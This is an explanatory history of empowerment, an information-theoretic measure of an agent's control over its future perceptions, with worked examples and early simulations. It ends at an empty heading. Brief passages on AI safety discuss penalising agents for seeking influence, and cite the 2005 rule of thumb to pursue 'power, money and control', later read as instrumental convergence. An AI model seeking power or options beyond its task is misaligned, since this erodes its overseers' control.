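# The History of Empowerment Research, from Artificial Life to AI Safety

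## What is empowerment?

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent can affect what it will later perceive. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, a video game character or a person. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire proposed the measure in 2005 as a general guide for adaptive behaviour, meant to work where nobody has specified a task. Empowerment is measured in bits and is based on information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and AI safety later adopted it. Some safety researchers want to limit empowerment in machines, and others want to protect it in humans.

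Empowerment measures how many distinguishable effects an agent can reliably produce, rather than how many actions it has. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagined an agent with a hundred different actions that it perceives as always having the same result. Such an agent has no control over the world. An agent with only two actions has more control if they reliably lead to two situations it can tell apart. Empowerment is also lower when the same action has different results on different occasions, as when a worn key turns the lock only some of the time.

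### From a loop to a channel

An agent and its surroundings form a perception-action loop, in which the agent's actions change the world and the world changes what the agent senses. *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, described this loop with three random variables at each time step. S is the agent's sensor reading, A is its action, and R is everything else, including the agent's body. The current R produces S, and the agent chooses A based on S. R and A then determine the next R, possibly with some randomness.

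The part of the loop from an action to a later sensor reading can be treated as a channel in Shannon's sense, where a sender puts in a signal and a receiver gets out a signal that may be garbled. Here the agent is both sender and receiver. It sends by acting and receives by sensing, with the world as the channel.

How much gets through is a matter of mutual information, the number of bits that one random variable tells us, on average, about another. For actions A and readings S,

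I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

H(S) is the entropy of the readings, which measures the uncertainty about them beforehand. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and eight equally likely outcomes have three. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known. If the actions don't affect the readings, knowing the action removes no uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information depends on the agent's habits as well as on the world. For example, suppose an agent has two buttons, one that always turns a lamp on and one that always turns it off. If it presses each button half of the time, its actions and the lamp's state share 1 bit. If it presses the "on" button nine times in ten, they share only 0.47 bits, because the lamp's state is then more predictable. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs achieves, so it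 depends only on the channel and not on the agent's habits.

Empowerment is this capacity for the channel that leads from a sequence of actions to a later reading. For n steps,

Eₙ = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, and S is the sensor reading right after the last of them. The number n is the horizon, the number of time steps ahead over which the measure counts the effects of actions. The result generally depends on where the agent starts, so researchers usually compute it state by state and can draw it as a map.

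### Three small cases

Klyubin and colleagues began with an infinite square grid. The agent can step left, right, forward or back, or stay put, and its sensor reports its exact position. In one step it can reach five cells, its own and the four neighbours. The kth step adds a ring of 4k cells, so in n steps the agent can reach 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Empowerment on this grid is the logarithm of that number, log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, for one step and log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, for two.

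The logarithm of a count appears because each action sequence leads to exactly one cell. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the final cell, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S), the uncertainty about where the agent ends up. Entropy over a fixed set of outcomes is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give this argument in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, for any discrete deterministic world, where empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach.

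The maximum matters even on the grid. An agent with two steps has 25 possible sequences but can reach only 13 cells, some by more sequences than others. Five sequences end back at the start, while only one leads to the cell two steps to the left. If the agent picked among the 25 sequences with equal probability, its choice would share 3.54 bits of information with its final position. Choosing the sequences so that all 13 cells come up equally often raises this to the maximum, 3.70 bits.

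The agent with the two reliable lamp buttons has an empowerment of 1 bit, since log₂ 2 is 1. Now let each button do the opposite of its job one time in ten. Both states of the lamp are still within reach, so a count of reachable states would still give 1 bit, but the capacity falls to about 0.53. Information theorists know this set-up as the binary symmetric channel, and MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, works it through for a disk drive that flips ten per cent of the bits it stores. For an error rate f,

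C = 1 − [f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))].

When f is 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.47, which is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains after a press. A fault in one press out of ten removes nearly half of the control, because the lamp alone does not reveal which presses misfired. At an error rate of one half, empowerment is zero. At an error rate of 1, each button always does the opposite of what it should, and empowerment is back at 1 bit because the choice of button again fully determines the lamp's state.

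For a single decision, 0.53 bits is better read as a score between no control and a dependable choice of two than as about half an option. MacKay explains capacity as the highest rate at which communication is possible with an arbitrarily small chance of error, and approaching that rate takes long codes over many uses of the channel. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about empowerment, which can be interpreted as a message rate only over repeated uses. An agent that presses a button once uses the channel only once, so that interpretation doesn't apply.

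Empowerment, measured in bits, also does not depend on how important an action's consequences are. A working switch gives 1 bit whether it controls a bedside lamp or a floodgate. Klyubin and colleagues considered this neutrality the main advantage of using information theory, because the measure then applies to any agent without an account of what its actions or states mean.

### How far ahead

The choice of horizon determines which features of the world affect empowerment. If the grid agent starts in the middle of a walled three-by-three room, it can reach five cells in one step. Its empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as on the open grid, because the walls do not yet stop it. In two steps it can reach all nine cells of the room, which gives 3.17 bits, compared with 3.70 on the open grid. At ten steps the room still gives 3.17 bits, while the open grid gives 7.79.

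Empowerment also varies within the room. From a corner the agent can reach only six cells in two steps, or 2.58 bits, so the middle is a better place to be. With four steps, however, it can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores 3.17 bits and empowerment no longer distinguishes between them. Salge and colleagues describe this effect of long horizons and a similar problem in perception. If an agent's sensors recorded every action it had ever taken, every sequence would count as a separate outcome wherever the agent stood. They call the problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because agents that know everything and can do everything find no structure in the world to guide them. They conclude that empowerment needs some limits on sensing and acting to be a useful guide, and they leave the right limits as an open question. Long horizons also require a lot of computation. Five actions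 make nearly ten million sequences of ten steps, so practical work depends heavily on approximation.

### What the agent could do, and what it can sense

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compared the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell", the body that remains. A prisoner who tries the locked door every hour has the same empowerment as one who never tries it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* treats the distribution of actions that attains the maximum as a device for scoring a state. The distribution does not predict behaviour, because an agent that seeks empowerment uses the scores to decide where to go and need not follow the distribution itself.

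*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. It calls the original quantity, the bits an agent could send into its future, "potential empowerment", and the bits that a particular way of behaving does send "effective empowerment". A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment sets off down the trails, taking different ones on different occasions. The paper observes that modern work does not always distinguish the two. The looser usage also appears outside the technical literature on empowerment. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, defines empowerment as the mutual information between actions and future states, without taking a maximum, and presents it alongside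 POWER, a measure of the ability to optimise reward across many possible goals.

An agent's empowerment also depends on what it can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning the page of a book with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if the sensor reports only which page is visible, but different results if it also reports the feel of the moving hand. In their second example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Similarly, a grid agent whose position sensor always gives the same reading has an empowerment of zero, however far it walks. Many later papers use the state of the world instead of the sensor reading. This makes no difference for an agent that senses the whole state, but it can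 make a large difference for one that senses little.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two buttons turns the lamp on. An agent that knows how the coin fell has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that does not know has zero, because the lamp turns on half of the time whichever button it presses.

Now suppose that the agent starts out not knowing the coin's state but sees the coin after its first step, and that its final reading shows only the lamp. The 2005 definition still gives zero over two steps because it is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions before it begins. A closed-loop version gives 1 bit because it lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen. Salge and colleagues expected the two versions to differ little in most scenarios, and the closed-loop one to require much more computation.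 Ji and colleagues nonetheless chose a closed-loop form, in which the input to the channel is a way of reacting to events instead of a fixed list of actions.

### Three uses

Much of the later research on empowerment is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and it defines the task. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from there on.

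Empowerment also assigns a number to each state, but it needs no reward to do so. That makes it a form of intrinsic motivation, which *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) defines as motivation from features of the agent's own architecture rather than from learned associations between action and reward. Curiosity is another form, but it can lead to different behavior. A curious agent seeks what it has yet to learn, while Salge and colleagues point out that an agent following empowerment can settle in a place it knows little about if it has plenty of options there.

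In the oldest use of the measure, an agent raises its own empowerment by moving towards states that offer more options. Researchers still pursue this use, and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes a policy whose reward is the empowerment of the states it visits. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) instead considered penalising an agent for its empowerment, to keep it out of positions of great influence, though they also listed faults in the proposal. An agent in a small locked room has more empowerment if it has the key, so such a penalty would discourage it from taking the key.

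An agent can also work to raise someone else's empowerment. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, sketched robots that protect a human partner this way, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the aim to language models that help people write code. The formula has the same form, but the human's actions are now the input and the human's future is the output. The machine's behaviour becomes part of the channel between them.

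## Why did artificial-life researchers propose it in 2005?

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv worked in artificial life, a field that studies living things by building simple versions of them, usually in software. Klyubin was a PhD student at Hertfordshire, where Polani and Nehaniv were on the staff. Anyone who built an adaptive system had to give it a utility function, which scores situations, or a fitness function, which scores designs in simulated evolution. They complained that most of these functions suited only one system and one task, so the designer had to write a new one whenever the task or the body changed. They asked how nature deals with this problem and whether there was a more general principle.

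### The survival argument

Learning by trial and error is dangerous because an animal may not survive what it tries. The usual explanation for how animals manage it is that evolution has already biased them away from fatal habits. In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues doubted that this was enough, because populations are finite and often small, and death is a crude form of feedback. *Keep Your Options Open* added that an individual or a population can try only a small fraction of the behaviours open to it, and that the results of selection arrive late.

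They therefore hypothesised that animals might have a signal of how good their present situation is, which they could act on within their own lifetimes. The signal would be local, meaning an animal could work it out without long experience or knowledge of the whole world. It would also be universal, with one principle for every species, although its values would depend on the animal's body and niche. The signal could also speed up evolution. Biologists picture reproductive success as a landscape over possible designs. Where the landscape is flat or jagged, a small change gives little indication of which direction is better, but immediate feedback would make the landscape smoother.

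Homeostasis partly meets this need. Both 2005 papers cite *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by Ross Ashby, a British pioneer in the study of control in animals and machines. An organism keeps "essential variables" such as body temperature and sugar level within limits, and any drift indicates which way it should act. The mechanism is simple and general, but the choice of variables is not, and different groups of organisms evolved different ones. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a signal as immediate as the one homeostasis provides, but that did not depend on a particular set of variables.

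The argument shows that a general signal would be useful, but not that one exists. Evolution could also have dealt with sparse feedback by producing many specialised signals. Salge and colleagues discuss the example of pain. A burned animal moves away from the fire because the burn hurts, without working out its chances of survival. The 2008 paper allowed for both kinds of signal. A general signal might guide behaviour where no specific drive had evolved yet, and over time it might "crystallize" into drives such as hunger or pain avoidance. The paper suggested some ways this could happen but did not commit to a mechanism.

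### Power, money and control

To find out what the signal might measure, Klyubin and colleagues looked at things that particular creatures seek. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status in its group, and a person with more money. None of these would work as a universal measure, since a bacterium has no use for money, but each gives the creature more options. Sugar keeps the bacterium alive longer, so it can move to more places. Status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets the person do more things.

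In their paper for the artificial-life conference, Klyubin and colleagues extended the pattern to politics. They remarked that animals strive for domination, and wrote, "Humans and even states strive for money, power and control." They called it a good rule of thumb that someone who does not know what to do should "choose actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control".

The advice applies only when everything else is equal and there is no better guide, but within those limits it seems prudent. Salge and colleagues later made the same case using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they reach that answer without imagining the rest of their lives with and without it. Most would also rather be rich than poor, and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues use the word "preparedness" for what these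 preferences have in common.

Seeking power is harder to justify as a universal principle than as a matter of prudence. Owning a corkscrew takes nothing from anyone else, but high status and domination come at the expense of others. The 2005 experiments each had a single agent, and the only other creature mentioned in discussing them was a hypothetical predator, so the question of how one agent's control might harm another did not arise. The researchers presented the pursuit of power as a sensible strategy that a designer might want to copy. AI safety researchers later treated a similar observation, called instrumental convergence, as a warning.

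### What the 2005 papers drew on

The two papers list only eleven and thirteen references. Apart from Ashby and the standard works on information theory, the most important influences they cite are a theory of perception, a board-game heuristic, a theory of control and the group's own work from the year before.

The theory of perception came from the American psychologist James Gibson, who argued in 1979 that animals normally see the world in terms of its affordances, or what they can perceive and do there, rather than as geometrical space filled with objects. This is why control that an agent cannot perceive adds nothing to its empowerment.

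Gibson would probably have disliked the mathematics. In the same book, he rejected Shannon's theory as an account of perception, arguing that the world does not communicate with an observer and that nobody can measure the information in perception as Shannon measured messages. Klyubin and colleagues quoted this objection and replied that Ashby and others had applied information theory to perception and action without assuming that anything intends to communicate. The definition of empowerment also avoids part of the objection, because the agent, not the world, is the sender in the channel.

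The idea of counting options came from the board game Othello. Players improved their strategy when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves available to a player in a given position. A player with more moves is better off on average, so seeking mobility is a good strategy, other things being equal. The 2008 paper described empowerment as a generalised form of mobility.

Information theory made the generalisation possible, and the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had already applied it to control. In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller gains by observing the system it controls. Let ΔH be the amount by which the controller reduces the system's entropy, and I(X; C) the information that the controller C has about the system's initial state X. Then

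ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I(X; C),

where the first term on the right is the best that a controller can do blind. Each bit it observes is worth at most one extra bit of order. In their example, the system is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without looking, the controller cannot make the switch any more predictable. If it looks, it gains one bit, and by flipping the switch only when it is at 1 it can make sure that the switch always ends at 0.

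Both founding papers of empowerment cite Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, which treated a controller as an "actuation channel". Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of an agent's actuation channel, but they used the term differently. Touchette and Lloyd's channel runs from the system's earlier state to its later one, and the control action determines which channel applies. In empowerment, the action is the channel's input. Touchette and Lloyd also had a different aim. They studied how a controller brings a system from many possible states to one target, while empowerment measures how many different futures an agent can reach from its current state.

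The remaining ideas came from the group's own 2004 papers. Earlier work, some of it by Polani and Nehaniv, had followed information from an agent's sensors to its actions. *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, added the return path, from actions through the world and back to the sensors. It also extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from a single time step to any number of steps.

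In one experiment they "injected" information into a simulated agent by setting its memory to a random state. After 15 steps they erased the memory, and after 30 steps they measured how much the agent's new memory state revealed about the original one. An evolutionary search found controllers that recovered some of the information. The surroundings never changed, so they could not hold the information. Instead, the agents stored it in their own position on the grid and later read it back with a sensor that pointed towards a signal source. In a second experiment, one agent passed information to another by pushing a box. The 2005 definition reuses the word "inject" for information an agent could put into the world and later pick up again.

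The other paper from 2004, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, states the problem that empowerment was meant to solve. The researchers evolved controllers to remember where on a grid they had started, and scored each one by how much its final memory revealed about the starting position. Only an outside observer could calculate that score. They wrote that an autonomous robot would need an objective it could evaluate from its own information, and that they had reason to think a simple information-theoretic one existed. Empowerment, introduced a year later, differed mainly in measuring the most information that could flow rather than the amount that did flow under a particular controller.

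### Ancestors named afterwards

Later papers by the Hertfordshire group list several more forerunners, none of whom the group cited in 2005. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll wrote in 1909 about the *Umwelt*, the world as a particular creature senses it and acts in it. The 2008 paper cites an article on whether robots have an Umwelt, and Salge and colleagues credited von Uexküll in 2013 with an early picture of the perception-action loop.

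In their 2017 paper on the laws of robotics, Salge and Polani mention three more thinkers, including Oesterreich and the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster. Oesterreich argued in 1979 that people should act so that different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes, and called this *Effizienzdivergenz*, or efficiency divergence. Of the three ideas, this is the closest to the formal definition because it requires both that outcomes differ and that the agent perceive the difference. Von Foerster's rule for conduct was "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." It closely resembles the 2005 slogan about keeping one's options open, but it counts choices regardless of whether they lead to different results.

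According to Salge and Polani's summary of the psychologist Martin Seligman's 1975 work on helplessness, people suffer mentally when their actions seem to have random outcomes or always the same outcome. Empowerment is zero in both situations if the choice of action doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

Psychologists and cyberneticists had reached similar ideas decades earlier, although these precedents don't show that the 2005 proposal drew on their work. Klyubin and colleagues may have known some of it without citing it, but the documented influences are Ashby, Gibson, Othello, and Touchette and Lloyd.

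### Ranking situations instead of rewarding learning

Empowerment was one of several task-free motivations. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed artificial curiosity, in which an agent's internal reward depends on how boring its surroundings are. The agent learns to avoid places that are fully predictable or hopelessly random. Related schemes rewarded an agent for improving its predictions, or matched the difficulty of its tasks to its skills. The survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes a typology by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan that calls such measures knowledge-based when they concern how well an agent can model its environment. Salge and Polani placed empowerment among the motivations concerned with competence and personal causation.

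The two lamp buttons from the earlier example show the difference. A curious agent presses them until it knows what they do, then loses interest. Its empowerment next to the buttons, as calculated by someone who knows what they do, is 1 bit both before it learns this and a year later. Learning does not itself increase empowerment, though an agent may need to learn in order to estimate its own.

Homeokinesis, which Ralf Der and colleagues proposed in 1999, is a dynamic version of homeostasis. A robot adapts so that its own model can predict what happens next. Predictability alone favours dull, stable situations, so designers have to add something to keep the robot's behaviour varied. Predictive information is a related measure that rewards variety directly. It is the mutual information between the past and future of a robot's sensor readings. In *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex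 Robotic Behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay (2013) explain that it is high when the readings are rich and the robot's actions still have predictable consequences. They expect a robot that maximises it to behave in varied ways without becoming chaotic.

Predictive information and empowerment are both mutual informations, but either can be positive while the other is zero. Suppose an agent can only watch a light that cycles through eight colours in a fixed order. Each reading determines the next, so successive readings share 3 bits of predictive information, but the agent's empowerment is zero because it can't affect the light. Now give the agent the two lamp buttons and let it press "on" at every step. Its readings never change, so its predictive information is zero, but its empowerment is 1 bit because it could have turned the lamp off. Klyubin and colleagues drew the same distinction in general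 terms, writing that predictive information depends on what the whole system does, while empowerment depends on what the agent itself could do.

This makes empowerment harder to compute. An agent can estimate predictive information from the readings it receives as it acts, but to calculate empowerment it has to know what would have followed from actions it did not take, which usually requires a model of the world. Empowerment also doesn't specify how to reach a better state, so the designer has to add a rule for choosing actions, such as always moving to the best neighbouring state.

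An agent that maximises empowerment may not explore much. In simulations from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), empowerment-maximising agents in a grid world preferred the middle of a room, went to the food source when their energy ran low, and alternated between the two places indefinitely. Salge and colleagues described empowerment as a complement to curiosity and related motivations, to be used once an agent knows how its surroundings work.

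### Three hypotheses

By 2013 the group's papers had made several claims about empowerment, some of them only implicitly. Salge and colleagues sorted these into three hypotheses.

The behavioural hypothesis is that natural evolution has produced organisms that, in the absence of specific goals, "behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". It predicts that empowerment-maximising agents should act like animals in comparable situations, and that the states people prefer should tend to have high empowerment. Salge and colleagues did not put forward for biology the stronger hypothesis that organisms actually compute empowerment, which would need an account of how they do it.

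The evolutionary hypothesis, which concerns bodies, holds that adaptation increases an organism's empowerment. Salge and colleagues trace it to Polani's *Information* (2009), a position paper on information as a possible "currency of life". Processing information uses energy, so a sense that registers nothing relevant to the animal's actions is wasteful, as is an action whose effects the animal cannot perceive. Fish that live in permanent darkness should therefore lose their eyes, and might gain from making sounds and listening for the echoes. Salge and colleagues suggested testing the hypothesis by evolving simulated agents for some other objective and seeing whether their empowerment rises. The test matters because lost eyes alone are weak support. The resources needed to maintain a useless organ would explain the loss without empowerment.

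The AI hypothesis is that empowerment gives artificial agents a task-independent motivation that helps with a range of goals. It could be true even if both biological hypotheses were false, since a useful engineering method need not exist in nature. Salge and colleagues acknowledged that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state its designer wants if that state has low empowerment. For instance, it will keep a balanced pole upright even if the designer wants the pole to fall to the right. Klyubin and colleagues had answered in 2008 that an agent can easily let an upright pole fall but may be unable to raise a fallen one. On this view, being in a state with high empowerment prepares an agent for goals it may later be given, but does not supply those goals.

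Salge and colleagues wrote that neither their review nor the field had settled any of the three hypotheses. They added that the hypotheses might not be testable in their general form, and that researchers would have to apply each one to a specific case.

Psychologists have since done this for the behavioural hypothesis. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026), Lidayan, Du and colleagues let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score. Players who discovered more of what the game offered also had higher empowerment. The paper cites earlier experiments with similar results, including one by Brändle and colleagues in which adults playing an alchemy game tended to create elements that made more reactions possible.

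The Crafter result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not rule out other explanations. Both adults' and children's progress also correlated with the variety of states they visited, and adults' progress correlated with the information they gained. Lidayan and colleagues estimated empowerment from the transitions each player had experienced, counted untried actions as giving little control, and added up the results over all states. A player who explores more for any reason will therefore tend to score higher on empowerment.

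## What did the early experiments show?

The Hertfordshire group and its collaborators spent the first decade mostly on simulations. They set up small worlds, calculated the empowerment of each state, and checked whether a human observer would also pick out the states with high values. They also let agents act on those values and used the values to evolve simulated sensors.

### A box and a maze

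In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues added a single box to the infinite grid. In five steps an agent in open space can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment there is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. When the box could not move, empowerment fell as the agent approached it, to a minimum of 5.86 bits, which corresponds to 58 cells. An agent next to the box cannot enter the box's cell. Walking around the box takes two extra steps, so the agent also cannot reach the two farthest cells directly behind it.

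When the agent could push the box, empowerment rose near it instead, to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent could still reach the same 61 cells, but its sensor also detected the box's position, and different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. 7.79 bits corresponds to about 220 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions.

Klyubin and colleagues then removed the box from the agent's sensor reading. This changed nothing for the fixed box, because it still limited where the agent could go. With the pushable box, empowerment was now 5.93 bits everywhere, because the box moved whenever the agent walked into it and so didn't affect the agent's position.

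The other world was a maze of ten by ten cells. In five steps, an agent could reach 11 cells from the worst-placed cell (3.46 bits of empowerment) and 46 from the best-placed (5.52 bits). Klyubin and colleagues also compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average distance to all the others. Cells with high empowerment tended to be close to the rest of the maze, but the match was rough.

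Empowerment and average distance match partly because, in a maze without randomness, empowerment depends on how many cells lie within a certain distance, and the average is calculated from the same distances. But an agent can calculate its empowerment knowing only its own neighbourhood, while calculating the average requires knowing the whole maze. According to Salge and colleagues, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found a similar relationship in 2008 in a box-pushing world and in random networks. The relationship broke down when the box lay beyond the agent's horizon, and in 2013 it was still not known in which kinds of world it would hold.

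### Evolving a sensor

The agents in these worlds had fixed bodies, but in their companion paper Klyubin and colleagues let simulated evolution design the agent's sensor, using empowerment as the fitness function. A source at the centre of a grid gave off a signal that weakened with the square of the distance. The agent had up to 20 detectors, which evolution could place anywhere in a 21-by-21 square around it. The sensor reported only which detector received the strongest signal. A design's fitness was its four-step empowerment minus a penalty of 0.001 for each detector. The researchers ran the search at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each, and kept the best designs.

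For an agent starting at the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits of empowerment, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. Its detectors formed a blob, and the agent could tell from the reading roughly where it was relative to the source. For an agent starting 20 cells away, the best sensor gave 3.25 bits. Its detectors formed an arc, and the agent could tell only the direction of the source.

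In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues repeated the search for every distance up to 20 cells. Blobs scored highest at distances up to 11 cells, and arcs scored highest from 12 onwards. Arcs also appeared in the population at shorter distances but scored lower than blobs. The researchers compared the switch to a phase transition and suggested that a single general principle might guide the evolution of many senses.

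Nobody programmed the two designs in advance, but the distance at which arcs replaced the other design probably depended partly on the set-up. Evolution could place detectors only within a square that reached ten cells from the agent. Arcs took over at about the distance where it could no longer place a detector at the source.

Klyubin and colleagues also reversed the experiment by fixing a sensor with 16 readings and evolving the agent's set of moves. Near the source, four moves were enough to reach the sensor's maximum of 4 bits. Repeated runs produced quite different sets of moves with the same score. The researchers explained that an agent can make up for differences between sets of moves by choosing its actions freely, while a sensor has to take information as the world supplies it. They predicted that evolution would shape actuators less tightly than sensors unless movement used substantial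 resources, as it does in real animals.

### Balancing a pole

Pole balancing is a standard exercise in control engineering. The controller has to keep a one-metre pole, hinged to the top of a cart, upright by pushing the cart back and forth. Engineers normally give the controller that goal, but in *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues gave it none. The controller could push with a force of 10 newtons in either direction, and its sensor reported the angle of the pole, rounded to one of 101 values. The researchers calculated empowerment over ten pushes, a span of about 0.6 seconds with 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible sequences.

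For a pole that starts at rest, empowerment is highest in the upright position. Beyond a certain angle it is zero, because the pole falls whichever sequence of pushes the agent picks. At each step, the controller calculated the ten-step empowerment of the state that each of its two pushes would lead to, and chose the push with the higher value. This "greedy" rule compared only the states one step ahead and included no plan for balancing, but it kept the pole upright.

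Some states in which the pole leans to one side while turning quickly back towards the vertical have 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright position, because ten pushes from there can produce a slightly greater variety of final angles. An experimenter can start the simulation in such a state, but the agent cannot reach one by its own pushes, and could not stay in it because the pole is moving. Klyubin and colleagues compared them to "Garden of Eden" states, which are states of a system that have no predecessor. The controller balanced the pole because the upright position had nearly the highest empowerment and was one it could maintain.

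### A robot dog and a book

The same paper reported a test on a physical robot, Sony's AIBO dog. The robot lay on a desk and could only tilt its head, which carried an infrared distance sensor. It moved its head to a random angle every two seconds, 1,000 times in all, and the researchers recorded the sensor reading after each movement. They put a book in front of the robot for 100 movements in every cycle of 200.

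The book changed the reading that each angle produced, so a robot that knew whether the book was there would have more empowerment than one that did not. Klyubin and colleagues did not give the robot this information. They ran an evolutionary search over two-state memories, whose state changed according to the latest action and reading, and selected the ones that raised empowerment most.

They repeated the search with actions and readings each sorted into 2 to 15 categories. Empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits without a memory, from 0.56 to 2.15 bits with the best evolved memories, and from 0.61 to 2.15 bits with knowledge of the book. Where knowledge of the book made a substantial difference, the memory usually recovered most of that difference, so it was acting as an indirect book detector.

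The robot moved at random rather than pursuing empowerment, and the researchers analysed the recording. They also arranged the test so that the book was the only outside factor that mattered. In 2013, Salge and colleagues described the experiment as a basic proof of principle and otherwise reported very little experience with empowerment on real robots.

### Calculating the maximum

In a world without randomness, researchers can calculate empowerment by counting outcomes. When an action can have several outcomes, they have to find the probability distribution over action sequences that gives the largest mutual information. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts from a table of p(s|a), the probability that sequence a leads to sensor reading s.

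1. Give every action sequence the same probability p(a).
2. Calculate how likely each reading is overall, q(s) = Σₐ p(a) p(s|a).
3. Score each sequence by how much its own outcomes differ from that overall mix, d(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/q(s)].
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Recalculate q(s) and d(a). The new estimate of empowerment is Σₐ p(a) d(a). Go back to step 4 until the estimate stops changing noticeably.

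An example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates these steps. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all the actions are equally likely, the mutual information between action and outcome is only 0.08 bits. The score d is about 0.01 bits for each of the 99 ordinary actions and 6.64 bits for the unusual one. Step 4 raises the probability of the unusual action from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and the other 99 share the remaining half. The estimate is now 1 bit, which is correct for two distinguishable outcomes. One round is enough because the outcomes don't overlap, but with noise the algorithm generally needs many rounds.

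The number of sequences is a much bigger problem than the number of rounds. An agent with k actions has kⁿ sequences of n steps. The pole-balancing controller had two actions and a ten-step horizon, which gave it 1,024 sequences. Doubling the horizon to twenty steps would have given it more than a million. The program also has to repeat the calculation for every state it considers moving to.

In the version for continuous worlds, the program compares sampled outcomes of each sequence with the predictions for every other one, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues typically used 125 sequences with 200 samples each, which requires about 3 million comparisons per round for a single state. With 1,024 sequences, it would require about 210 million.

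Another limit is that calculating empowerment requires knowing what untried actions would lead to. Anthony (2017) called this the problem of the "God view" in a Hertfordshire doctoral thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*. Anthony noted that an imperfect model also works, though less well, and that other methods need similar knowledge.

### Looking further ahead

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv dealt with the growing number of action sequences by discarding most of them. Their "impoverished empowerment" considers all short sequences from the current state and keeps only the few that contribute most to empowerment. It then extends those sequences from their endpoints, discards most of the results, and repeats the process. According to Jung and colleagues, this lengthens the horizon more than tenfold for a similar amount of computation.

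A little noise helped. Without it, two sequences that end in neighbouring cells count as much as two that end far apart. Noise makes neighbouring cells harder to distinguish, so the method gives more weight to sequences that lead to clearly different places.

Anthony also described a problem that a longer horizon does not solve, which is that empowerment treats all reachable states as equal. Two positions get the same score if each leads to ten others, even if one set of ten is all dead ends. Anthony developed soft-horizon empowerment, which takes account of the options that would remain after the agent has acted. A second measure, "strategic affinity", compares two sequences of actions by how similar their possible futures are, so that an agent can group them into strategies.

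Anthony tried these ideas on games. One experiment, based on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, aimed to find strategically different actions. In another, based on Pac-Man, the agent was the prey. Anthony reported "intuitive" behaviours, similar to what a person might try. This is a judgement about how the behaviour looks, and is little evidence of how the method compares with a good player or a program written for the game.

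### Continuous worlds

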